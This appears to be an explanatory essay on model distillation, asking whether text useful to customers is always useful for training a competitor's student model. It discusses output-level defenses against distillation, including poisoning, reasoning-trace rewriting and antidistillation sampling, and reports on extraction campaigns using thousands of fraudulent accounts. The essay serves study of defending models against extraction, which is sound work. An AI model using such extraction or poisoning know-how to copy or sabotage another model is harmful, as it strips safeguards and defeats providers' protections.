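# Is any language model output that is useful to a human also usable training data?

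## How one model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation is a method of training one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own products by training a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on a large model's answers to many questions until it can do much of what the large one does. The teacher can also belong to a different company, since anyone who can buy its answers can collect them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how much to ask. Providers, the companies that sell access to a model, care about this in 2026 because a competitor can acquire expensive abilities at a fraction of the cost and because, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the copy is unlikely to keep the original's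 safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

A provider might respond by changing the text it sells so that the text still helps customers but no longer helps train a student model. Some people think this cannot work because any text that informs a human reader will also teach a model. Whether they are right depends on what a student model learns from a text.

### Predicting the next token

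A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, write this as p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ; θ), where x₁…xₜ is the text so far, xₜ₊₁ is a candidate for the next token, and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and very little on any other token. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 draws.

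Distillation of language models usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning. The trainer shows the student a question together with the first part of the teacher's answer, and reads off the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln p(teacher's next token | question and answer so far)

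If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. In a gradient step, the training program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in that direction. If training raises the probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92, and the combined probability of the other tokens falls by 0.2 because the probabilities must sum to one. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The loss for the whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens, so a 300-token answer supplies 300 of these corrections.

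Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's tokens, whatever they are. The loss does not measure whether the answer is true, clear, or useful to the person who asked for it.

### From old answers to new questions

Each training step raises the probability of an answer's tokens given the tokens before them. The student memorizes some of the training text this way, but its predictions for all other text also change, for better or worse, because it uses the same weights for every text.

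Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give a formula for this side effect. Let L be the student's loss on a set of other questions, the ones the trainer really cares about. To a first approximation, the value of one gradient step on answer y to question x is

v(x, y) = −⟨∇L, ∇ ln p(y | x)⟩

The first term in the brackets, including the minus sign, is the direction that would most quickly improve the student on the other questions. The second term is the direction in which the weights move when the student trains on this answer. The brackets measure how far the two directions agree. Training on the answer improves the student on questions outside the training set when v is positive and makes it worse on them when v is negative. Defenders hope to find answers that are right for the customer but have a negative v.

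Over thousands of ordinary answers, the parts of each training step that are specific to one question tend to point in different directions and largely cancel, while the parts that many answers share add up. If ten thousand worked problems include converting years into months before multiplying, training reinforces the conversion ten thousand times, but the particular figures in any one problem only once or twice. This picture is simplified, and researchers have to find out by experiment how far a given student generalizes, so they test it on questions they have kept out of the training data.

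### Full probabilities and text alone

The modern use of the word "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Hinton and his colleagues worked with image and speech classifiers and had full access to the teacher. They trained the student on the correct label and on the teacher's full list of probabilities, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a very small probability that is still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". That ratio reflects how the teacher groups images, which is information the correct label alone doesn't include.

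Hinton and colleagues trained a small network, the student, to recognize handwritten digits from a standard dataset. It made 146 test errors when it trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a larger network, the teacher, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after the researchers raised a single number, its bias toward answering "3", to the value that worked best on the test. It had learned about 3s from the other digits, because the teacher's probabilities showed which 2s look a little like a 3. So a student can acquire an ability that no single training example displays. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the result does not carry over directly to a student that has only text.

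A customer who buys text sees the tokens that the software drew and none of the probabilities behind them. If the teacher gave "so" a probability of 0.7 and "therefore" 0.3, the text contains one word or the other. The loss of information is smaller than it looks, provided the student gets enough text. Averaged over many draws, the text-only loss at a given point equals

−Σ p(token; teacher) · ln p(token; student)

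with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, and this average is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. Text alone therefore pulls the student toward the same target as full probabilities would. It does so with more noise, and the student needs more examples to get there.

Most distillation by outsiders now has to work from text. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that providers widely offered token probabilities in the early years, but many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, and few deployed models still expose them.

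### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working of the problem, before they give a final answer. Allouah and colleagues give the trace for a school problem about how far Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The answer is 999,000 miles. A student model that trains on only the answer gets a handful of tokens, which would help very little with a different problem. The trace shows that a year has three four-month periods, multiplies 37,000 by 3 to get 111,000 miles a year, and multiplies that by 9. Each step is a separate training target, and similar steps appear in other problems.

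That is the main reason developers value traces as training data. According to Libon and colleagues, the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when OpenAI compared students on coding and defensive security tasks, those given the exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, traces are a prime target for unauthorized distillation, and companies typically hide the full reasoning from users. Several show a summary instead.

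### Three kinds of output-level defense

Once an answer has left the provider's servers, the provider cannot see what the customer does with it. It can ban suspicious accounts, or mark its text so as to recognize it later in somebody else's model. An output-level defense acts on the answer itself, before the customer receives it. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, sorts these defenses into three groups:

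- Altering text ("perturbation"): the provider changes the wording of an answer and tries to keep its meaning.
- Inserting errors ("poisoning"): the provider replaces some correct answers with plausible wrong ones.
- Withholding text ("throttling"): the provider strips out the reasoning or cuts the answer short.

Jiang's example of the first group is paraphrasing by a second model. For Libon and colleagues, perturbation also includes methods that intervene earlier, during the teacher's token sampling, such as Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling.

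### How studies measure the two kinds of usefulness

To evaluate a defense, researchers measure how it affects both the student's training and reader value, which is how much an output helps the customer who asked for it. They usually estimate reader value by teacher accuracy, the share of questions the teacher answers correctly with the defense on, using a test with known answers, often in mathematics.

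To measure training value, researchers train a student on the teacher's outputs and test it on new questions. The student's accuracy indicates training value only when compared with the undistilled baseline, which is the same student's score before it trained on any teacher output. Suppose a student scores 30% at the start, 60% after training on ordinary outputs and 45% after training on defended ones. The defense has halved the gain, but the defended text still raised the competitor's score by 15 points. That remaining gain is the figure needed to judge whether useful text can be useless for training.

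Savani and colleagues found that their untrained student models scored very low, so for the baseline they gave them worked examples in the prompt that showed the correct output format. Without these examples, part of an apparent gain in mathematics could come from the student learning how to present answers.

Jiang divides the score of the student trained on defended outputs by the score of a student trained on undefended ones, without a baseline of this kind, and counts a ratio near 1 as a failed defense. This is reasonable if the student learned a lot from the undefended outputs. But Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, and a student that starts close to its final score will produce a ratio near 1 even if it learns almost nothing from either set of outputs. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the defended outputs were still useful for training.

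Teacher accuracy is also a limited measure of how useful an answer is to a reader. Savani and colleagues let the model write its reasoning, then append a cue for the final answer and grade only what follows the cue. A response can therefore be graded correct even if no customer could follow its reasoning. Such reasoning does occur in practice. One trace that Allouah and colleagues collected breaks down after a sentence into the word "raiding", repeated line after line.

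People notice differences between reasoning traces that a test of the answers alone would not detect. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 participants to rate four kinds of trace, all paired with correct answers. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, participants gave 3.46 out of 5 to traces from DeepSeek's R1 model and 4.84 to short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

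Allouah and colleagues try to fill this gap with a separate score. A language model rates each trace from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify its steps, see their relevance and check them. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of a human rater (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparison covered only one rater and thirty traces.

Trust is even harder to measure. O'Shei argues that customers who let a model act on its own need to see its reasoning, because the first sign of a problem often appears there and they may have to stop the model before it does damage. A provider that withheld the reasoning could keep the same teacher accuracy but deprive these customers of something they had paid for.

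Student accuracy is also a limited measure, because it covers only the task being tested. A student model whose mathematics has not improved may have learned something else from the same text, such as a way of laying out code, which a mathematics test will not detect.

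## The claim in four strengths, and three views of it

People who argue that a provider cannot sell useful text without also selling training data mean different things. Some mean only that a student model will learn something from the text. Others mean that it will learn as much from altered text as from the original, or that it will become as capable as the teacher model. One experiment can refute some of these claims without refuting the others.

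### Four versions of the claim

| Version | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Something to learn | Every useful output contains something that some learner could learn. | A useful output from which no learner, human or machine, could learn anything |
| 2. Some gain | A student trained on useful outputs beats its undistilled baseline. | Outputs that keep their reader value but do not lift the student above its baseline, whatever its trainer does with them |
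| 3. Equal gain | As long as altered outputs stay useful, a student gains about as much from them as from unaltered ones. | An alteration that preserves reader value and clearly reduces the student's gain |
| 4. Full copy | A student trained on useful outputs reaches the teacher's ability. | A student that stays well behind the teacher after training on plenty of useful outputs |

Version 1 is nearly true by definition, because a customer who finds an answer useful has usually learned something from it. It is also too weak to worry a provider. For example, a new random password is useful to the person who asked for it, but anyone who learns from it learns only the password, which does not help a student answer any other question.

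Version 4 is false as a general rule, even when the provider does not alter its text. In one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, an undefended teacher with seven billion weights correctly answered 87% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A student with three billion weights, trained on the teacher's traces, answered about 57% correctly. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the teacher scored 62% and the student 15%.

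Greenblatt (2025), in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post for the safety organization Redwood Research, writes that a developer can cheaply reproduce a model's performance, "mostly or fully", by training a weaker model on its outputs. Greenblatt mainly has in mind a student about as large as the teacher. The best case is a teacher that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones, and a student that is the same model before that training. Greenblatt is less sure how cheaply a developer can copy what a teacher learned in pretraining, its long initial training on a huge body of text. The Frontier Model Forum writes of "minimal performance loss" without stating such conditions. Greenblatt's account implies that a large student may match a provider's model even if a small one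 cannot.

Most of the dispute concerns versions 2 and 3, and defenders, too, differ over which of them they are trying to refute. Some want text that does not improve a student at all, which would refute version 2. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set a lower bar. They look for a way of rewriting reasoning traces that satisfies two conditions:

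Acc(student, original traces) − Acc(student, rewritten traces) > δ

Acc(teacher, original traces) − Acc(teacher, rewritten traces) ≤ ε

Acc stands for accuracy on test questions, δ is a large margin and ε is a small one. Neither line includes the undistilled baseline, so rewritten traces can meet both conditions, and refute version 3, while the competitor still gains from them. In the earlier example, the student rose from 30% to 45% instead of 60%, which meets the student condition for any δ below 15 points.

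A refutation of version 2 also has to deal with everything a trainer might do with the text. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, build this into their statement of the provider's problem, which in slightly simplified notation is

max over D in B of [ min over A in F of E L(A(D); x) ]

D is the collection of outputs the provider releases, and B is the set of collections it would be willing to release. A is a training procedure, F is the set of procedures the competitor might use, and E L(A(D); x) is the resulting student's average loss on new questions x. The provider wants that loss to be high even when the competitor picks the procedure in F that minimizes it. Adding a procedure to F can only help the competitor, so an experiment with a passive student, which trains on every output as it comes, can refute version 2 only for passive students.

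A trainer can always discard the text and keep the student as it was, so a provider can at best reduce the gain from training to zero. When Jiang trained a student on answers without their reasoning, the student's score on competition mathematics fell to 31.4%, well below where it had started. A competitor who tested that student would go back to the earlier one.

### The case for the claim

People make the claim as an informal argument, not as a theorem. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less effective for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, replied that this was "essentially impossible". This reply is version 3 of the claim, because the commenter denies that a provider can reduce training value at all while quality stays the same.

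Jiang states version 2 as "any API output that is useful to legitimate users is also useful for distillation". (An API is the interface through which customers' software sends questions to a model.) Jiang argues that distillation extracts the mapping from prompts to responses, which is also what customers pay for. In an experiment with paraphrasing, the student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% on competition mathematics, against 67.8% for the student trained on the originals. From this Jiang infers version 3, that an alteration which keeps an answer correct and preserves its meaning also preserves its training value, but calls this an empirical observation from one pair of models, not an impossibility proof. Jiang's ratios also leave out the student's starting score, so they do not show that either student gained much.

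Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They compare a researcher who asks a model to prove a theorem with a competitor who asks for the same proof in order to train on it. A provider that leaves out steps makes more work for the competitor but also gives the researcher a worse proof. They argue that if the provider keeps the information and changes only its form, the competitor should be able to reconstruct something close to the original reasoning. They conclude that defenses applied to single responses are "likely incapable" of preventing distillation.

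None of these authors lays the argument out in steps, but what they rely on comes to roughly this:

1. A useful output lets a reader with limited time and computation do or predict something that the reader could not do or predict before.
2. A competitor can get the same output, because a competitor is also a customer.
3. A student can be made to process the text at least as well as that reader does.
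4. Therefore the student can gain from the output what the reader gains.

The limit on computation in premise 1 matters because a text can contain facts that nobody can extract. An encrypted letter contains its message but does not help a reader who lacks the key. The argument is about usable information, meaning what a given kind of reader or model can extract with the computation it has.

Premise 2 holds well for a single request. In Anthropic's example of the prompts it attributes to competitors, the model must act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning. Any company might send such a prompt. Anthropic also describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed competitors' requests with those of ordinary customers. The premise is weaker for requests in bulk, because tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent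 from hundreds of coordinated accounts, form a pattern that reveals distillation. Anthropic used other evidence, such as IP addresses and request metadata, to identify the companies behind three such campaigns. A provider that recognizes a competitor can refuse to serve it or give it worse text than everyone else gets. Neither would refute the claim, which concerns text that remains useful to whoever receives it.

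The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which covers two different ways for a model to process text. A model can read an answer in its prompt and use it on the question at hand, much as a person would. Training instead makes the teacher's tokens more likely, whether or not the student can follow the reasoning. A model might therefore make good use of a text in its prompt but improve very little when trained on it.

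Supporters can reply that a trainer is free to combine the two. If the trainer has any model that can read the text as well as the customer does, that model can rewrite the text into a form that suits training. Javaheri and colleagues rely on this when they say that reconstructed reasoning need not match the original, as long as it is good enough to teach a student model to solve harder problems than it can now. The reply fails if the teacher is so far ahead that a specialist can follow a terse proof but none of the trainer's models can. Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on which models the trainer has.

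The argument's conclusion also falls short of version 2, because the reader may gain only a single fact. A traveler who learns that the last train leaves at 23:40 has gained something useful. A student model that learns the same fact satisfies version 1 but will do no better on other questions. To reach version 2, the argument needs the gains from many outputs to add up to a skill.

### Correct answers as labels

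Another argument for version 2 applies however well the student can follow the teacher's text. If the student gets a question wrong and the teacher gets it right, the competitor gains a label (the correct output for a training example) that it did not have. It can train the student directly on the teacher's answer, or let the student make its own attempts and reinforce those whose results match that answer. In the second case, the teacher's wording makes no difference because the student trains on its own reasoning. A provider could spoil the label only by giving a wrong answer, which the customer would also receive.

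Jiang suggests that a competitor could use final answers in this way to get around a provider that withholds the reasoning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *What I learned this week*, describes a commercial version, in which a company sells a coding product that runs on another company's model. The user goes back and forth with the model ten times or more until the code works. The company then trains its own model to produce code like the version the user accepted. Because the company selects its training data by whether the user was satisfied, code that is useful to the user can hardly fail to be useful for training.

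Even a grade alone can serve as a training signal. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a rubric to guide another model's reinforcement learning.

The argument has limits. Reinforcing successful attempts works only if the student sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of a success in 20 attempts is 2%, and most rounds of training on that problem contain nothing to reinforce. Many useful outputs, such as advice on how to word a difficult letter, have no final answer to compare with. If a public dataset already supplies the correct answers, the teacher's answers add no new labels.

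Distilling abilities that a model acquired through reinforcement learning is also "much, much cheaper" than the reinforcement learning itself, according to Greenblatt. A competitor that can use the teacher's text only as an answer key still has to pay for much of that training. The label argument makes version 2 plausible for questions that are within the student's reach and have checkable answers. It does not support version 3, because a student may gain much less from an answer key than from worked solutions.

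### The case against the claim

A customer wants one answer now, but training has to make the student better at questions that nobody put to the teacher, and it can do this only by changing the student's weights. The formula for the value of a training step showed that a step on a correct answer can change the weights in a way that makes the student worse at other questions. A text could therefore be right for the customer and useless or harmful as training data. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce such outputs, which stay accurate and coherent for customers but are "misleading for distillation".

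The customer also brings knowledge and a purpose to the text. Someone who wants to know what nine children spent on lunch can skip an irrelevant phrase, fill in a missing step and take the total from the last line. For a passive student, the loss counts the tokens of the irrelevant phrase like any others, so training makes the student more likely to write that phrase.

In an April 2025 talk, Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind antidistillation sampling, asked whether a company can let people generate text from its model (the teacher) without that text improving another model (the student) trained on it. Kolter gave both a commercial reason for wanting this and a safety reason, which was that people need time to understand the abilities of the newest closed models before anyone can clone them. The method picks tokens that have a high probability under the teacher but would make a proxy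 student worse if it trained on them. The proxy stands in for the competitor's model, which is unknown.

Kolter said the method "kind of" works. When it lowered the teacher's accuracy to about 70%, a drop Kolter put at a quarter to a third, the student did no better than its original baseline. When the teacher's accuracy was about 80%, the student reached about 45% instead of 62%. Adding randomness to the teacher's choice of tokens hindered the student much less. Even when this lowered accuracy to 50%, the teacher's text was still fairly useful for training. Most of the method's altered traces looked reasonable, with odd intrusions such as computer protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

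Kolter called the method an initial exploration and said it was not yet practical. It needs extra computation for each token, it reduces accuracy more than a company would accept, and a competitor could probably get around it by filtering the text. By these figures, the method eliminated a passive student's entire gain only when it also made the teacher wrong far more often. This does not refute version 2, because the outputs also lost reader value. But it does show that training value can fall faster than teacher accuracy, at least for a passive student, which is hard to explain if training value and reader value are the same thing.

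Hartman and colleagues looked for parts of a trace that matter to a student but not to a reader. They deleted sentences in which the teacher plans its next step, expresses doubt or checks its work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". These sentences influence how the reasoning continues but contain no fact or calculation about the problem, and deleting them does not change the final answer. To find out whether students pick up this structure, they ranked the sentences of each trace by how strongly a model drew on them when it processed later sentences. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the teacher's ranking and the student's rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after, so most of the agreement did not come from the teacher's text.

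Some readers may also need such sentences. O'Shei's point about customers who supervise a model applies here, since a sentence that flags a mistake is an early sign of trouble. Someone who only wants the answer loses nothing when the provider deletes that sentence.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) builds on earlier findings that students gain a great deal by imitating the style of a teacher's reasoning. Its method steers the teacher into other styles during generation, such as dense technical jargon or reasoning that starts down a wrong path and then turns back. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that this consistently reduced what students learned and largely preserved correct answers. They would give the altered text only to users whom a separate detector has flagged as malicious, and everyone else would get the normal text. The altered text therefore does not need to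 be as good for a reader as the original, and a customer who had to read through a deliberate wrong turn would probably find it worse.

Several of these differences shrink if the trainer cleans the output before training. If a reader can tell that a phrase is irrelevant, a trainer can hire people or run a model to find and remove it. Deleted sentences are harder to fix because cleaning doesn't restore them, though Javaheri and colleagues expect that a model could fill many of the gaps from the remaining text. The case against the claim is strongest when the student needs something that the reader doesn't miss and the trainer can't restore.

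### A question of price

Allouah and colleagues open their paper by saying that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. On this view, a provider can lower the training value of its text but probably cannot remove it, and the question is how much usefulness customers lose for a given drop in the performance of a student model trained on that text. The idea is older than the dispute over reasoning traces. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) described a curve that relates how useful a model is to its users with how useful it is to someone copying it.

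In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points and a passive student's by 23. A student whose trainer gave more weight to the most helpful traces lost only 5 points. A provider might consider a defense that harms a competitor nearly five times as much as it harms customers, but against the second student this defense harms both equally.

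Jiang's results show how simpler defenses affect both the teacher's and the student's scores. Cutting answers off at 1,024 tokens lowered the teacher's scores by 1.4% on average and the student's by 1.5%. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's scores by 31% and the student's by 19%, so it hurt the teacher's customers more than the competitor training the student.

Providers can probably tolerate very little loss in the teacher's performance. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative drop would be too much, because customers can switch to a rival whose model is less protected but better. They make an exception for particular subjects where the danger is high enough to justify withholding useful answers. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it from answering cybersecurity questions, even for honest customers. These safeguards reportedly foiled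 a competitor that wanted to use the answers to improve a model's hacking skills.

Altering the output can also cost the competitor money. Patel guesses that it might take a trillion tokens to capture most of what a leading model can do, but admits to having no idea whether that is right. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $25 million, which Patel calls "nothing". If an alteration halved what the student gained from each token, and buying twice as many tokens made up the difference, the bill would rise to $50 million. That would not stop a large company, though it might stop a small one. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present their method as this kind of deterrent. They want the competitor to spend money collecting altered text and discover only during training that it is of little use.

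Libon and colleagues argue that whether a defense works is undefined until someone states how many requests the competitor can make, how many different questions it has, and what the provider's interface lets it send and see. For example, a competitor with few questions but many requests can repeat the same question until it gets a better trace.

Someone who sees a trade-off between protecting outputs and keeping them useful can accept version 2 but has to reject version 3. If student models gained as much from altered text as from the original, altering it would hurt customers without protecting the provider. When altering text hurts customers a lot, other kinds of defense become more attractive. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kolter, note in conference slides that hiding a model's reasoning is worse for users and that competitors can break this defense. Their own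 work is on detecting whether another model has trained on a teacher's outputs.

### Where the views part

Supporters of the claim argue that if a text informs a reader, it can also improve a student model trained on it. Critics reply that the reader and the student differ in what they can extract from a text and in what they need. Information theory has exact results about what a learner can get from a text, but the two sides disagree about whether those results apply to a student that learns by small changes to its weights.

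They also disagree about which features of a text make it useful to people and which make it useful to student models. If the features are the same, an alteration that makes the text less useful to people will also make it less useful to student models. If student models depend heavily on style or on sentences that readers skip, a provider could remove those and hurt the models more than the readers. People who see a tradeoff want to know how much of the harm to the student model remains after a competent trainer has selected and cleaned the text, and how much usefulness customers lost in exchange.

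The last disagreement is over whether a student model needs more than a human reader does. The student may need the reasoning behind an answer, or thousands of answers, when a single answer without reasoning is enough for the reader.

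## What information theory shows and does not show

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to work out how much data a channel such as a telephone line can carry. His measures describe an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, having a text is enough to get the information in it, which seems to favor the claim, but customers and student models have limited computing power.

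### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an unknown Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. A multiple-choice question with four equally likely options has 2 bits. Entropy is also the lowest average loss anyone can reach in predicting Y, if the loss uses base-2 logarithms.

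The mutual information between a text X and the unknown Y is the amount by which the text lowers the uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the text. If a hint narrows the four options to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Now suppose that a messenger passes the hint on but names the wrong pair of options one time in ten. The mutual information between the garbled hint and the answer is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Someone who receives only the garbled hint can translate it, summarize it or study it for a year without getting above 0.53 bits. This is a case of the data processing inequality. If Z is made from X alone, then

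I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let W stand for what the teacher model knows, X for the text a competitor has collected and θ for the student's weights after training. If the student learns about the teacher only from that text, then I(θ; W) ≤ I(X; W). *Position* (2026), a paper on which business tasks need a large model, also concludes that a student cannot extract more about the task than its training text contains. The inequality sets an upper limit on what the student learns, but supporters of the claim need a lower limit. A student that learned nothing would also satisfy the inequality.

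If a customer learns something from the text that no amount of thinking could have revealed, the mutual information is above zero, and a learner with unlimited computing power could also gain from the text. That supports version 1, which says only that some learner could learn something, but versions 2 and 3 are about student models with limited computing power.

### Two primes and their product

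The product of two random primes of about 300 digits each determines both primes, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. Publishing the product therefore reduces the uncertainty about the primes from roughly 2,000 bits to zero. By Shannon's measure, the product contains complete information about the primes, but nobody knows how to extract it in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same example. A model can work out the product if it reads the two primes first, but it is very unlikely to predict the primes if it reads the product first.

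No one has proved that factoring must be hard, and factoring methods are improving. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 AI agents found a way to use fewer computing resources to factor the 1,024-bit numbers used in older encryption. Numbers of 2,048 bits, the size in this example, remain secure. A month later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". An observer may therefore be able to get more out of the same text as methods improve.

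Suppose instead that someone already has the product, and a friend sends the two primes. The product determines the primes, so the message contains zero bits of new information in Shannon's sense, although it may save the recipient centuries of computing. Much of the language model output that people pay for is like this. The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from reading the solution. Finzi and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AlphaZero, a program that learned next to nothing by Shannon's measure, yet reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

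Mutual information can thus be large when a text is useless to its reader and zero when it is very useful. For worked solutions, even version 1 has to use the everyday meaning of "learn" rather than Shannon's measure.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. They start from a class V of predictors, which are the methods of prediction that the observer is able to use. The best loss within the class, given the text, is

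H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x), over all predictors f in V

where f(y | x) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer y after reading text x. H_V(Y) is the best loss without the text. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that V let the observer ignore the text, so usable information is never negative.

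Suppose that the hint about the four options is in Hungarian, and V consists of the guesses open to people who don't read Hungarian. They can do no better than give each option a probability of 1/4, with or without the hint. Their loss is 2 bits either way, so the usable information is zero. After someone translates the hint, these readers can give the two remaining options 1/2 each, which lowers their loss to 1 bit. The translation raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, although the translator added nothing to the hint. The data processing inequality prevents mutual information from rising in this way. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decrypting a message.

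Trainers and providers can both use this result. A trainer who has a model expand a terse proof into small steps adds no Shannon information about the teacher, but may make the text much more useful to the student. The data processing inequality therefore does not imply that cleaning collected text is futile. A provider can hope to reduce the information a student can use without reducing what a customer can use, because the student and the customer may belong to different classes.

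A collection of texts that is useful on average can also contain texts that make a model's predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for a single text and answer. It can be negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring the text. If a misleading passage lowers the probability the model assigns to the right answer from 1/4 to 1/8, the passage's value is −1 bit.

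### When a reader's gain implies a student's gain

Let R be the class of predictors available to a human reader and S the class available to the student. Suppose that S contains R, so that the student could use any method by which the reader gets from the text to a prediction. The best predictor in a larger class is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so

H_S(Y | X) ≤ H_R(Y | X)

With the text, then, the student can predict at least as well as the reader. Xu and colleagues prove this for any two classes where one contains the other. Their result doesn't show that the text lowers the student's loss as much as the reader's, because the student may also predict better than the reader without the text. If the text lowers the reader's loss from 2 bits to 1, but the student's loss was already 0.5 bits, the student may gain nothing. A competitor with a strong model is in this position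 for every question its model can already answer.

A lower limit on the student's gain follows from the definition. The gain is H_S(Y) − H_S(Y | X), and the last term is at most H_R(Y | X). Therefore

I_S(X → Y) ≥ H_S(Y) − H_R(Y | X)

The right-hand side is positive when the student predicts worse without the text than the reader does with it. If the student's loss starts at 1.8 bits and the reader's loss with the text is 1 bit, the student can gain at least 0.8 bits.

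So a reader's gain implies a gain for the student if the student's class contains the reader's and the student doesn't already know what the reader learns. The containment condition makes precise the weakest premise of the informal argument, that a student can process the text at least as well as the reader. Containment is plausible when the reader is a customer reading a school-level explanation and the student is a competitor's good open model. It is doubtful when only a specialist can follow the text, and it fails if the reader knows something the competitor can't find out.

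### An answer locked with a private key

Suppose a customer asks a yes-or-no question whose answer is equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The provider and the customer share a secret random bit, the key. The provider combines the answer with the key using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ, and sends only the result.

| Answer | Key | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
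| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A customer who holds the key recovers the answer and gains one bit. Someone without the key who sees a 1 knows only that the answer and the key differ, so both answers remain equally likely. That person gains zero bits, and more computing power would not help. If the provider uses a new key bit for each answer, even a million such outputs teach a student without the keys nothing. The outputs are still useful to the customer, so version 2 can't be true of all useful outputs. The example is consistent with version 1, because the customer did learn something.

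If the provider uses the same key bit twice, a competitor who knows one of the answers can work out the bit and read the other answer. The provider can share less key material by stretching one short key with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can tell from real randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no learnable structure for an observer with limited computing power.

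In practice this rarely helps a provider, because imitators are also customers, and the provider would have to withhold keys from them while giving keys to honest customers.

In everyday use, the closest thing to a key is the context of a conversation. The reply "Yes, the second one" is useful to the person who asked but means nothing to someone who sees only the reply. The relevant quantity is how much a text adds to what the observer already has, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information. But an imitator wrote the prompt, so it knows which options were listed and can put the prompt and the reply into the training data together. A company that resells a model inside its own product and stores its users' conversations can do the same.

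Two exceptions remain. A trainer who gathers model outputs from public web pages often lacks the prompts. A customer may also know things that were never in the prompt. For example, a nurse who knows a patient well can get more out of a general remark about side effects than a stranger could. But the provider doesn't know what the nurse knows, so it can't make its answers depend on that knowledge.

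### From reading a text to learning from it
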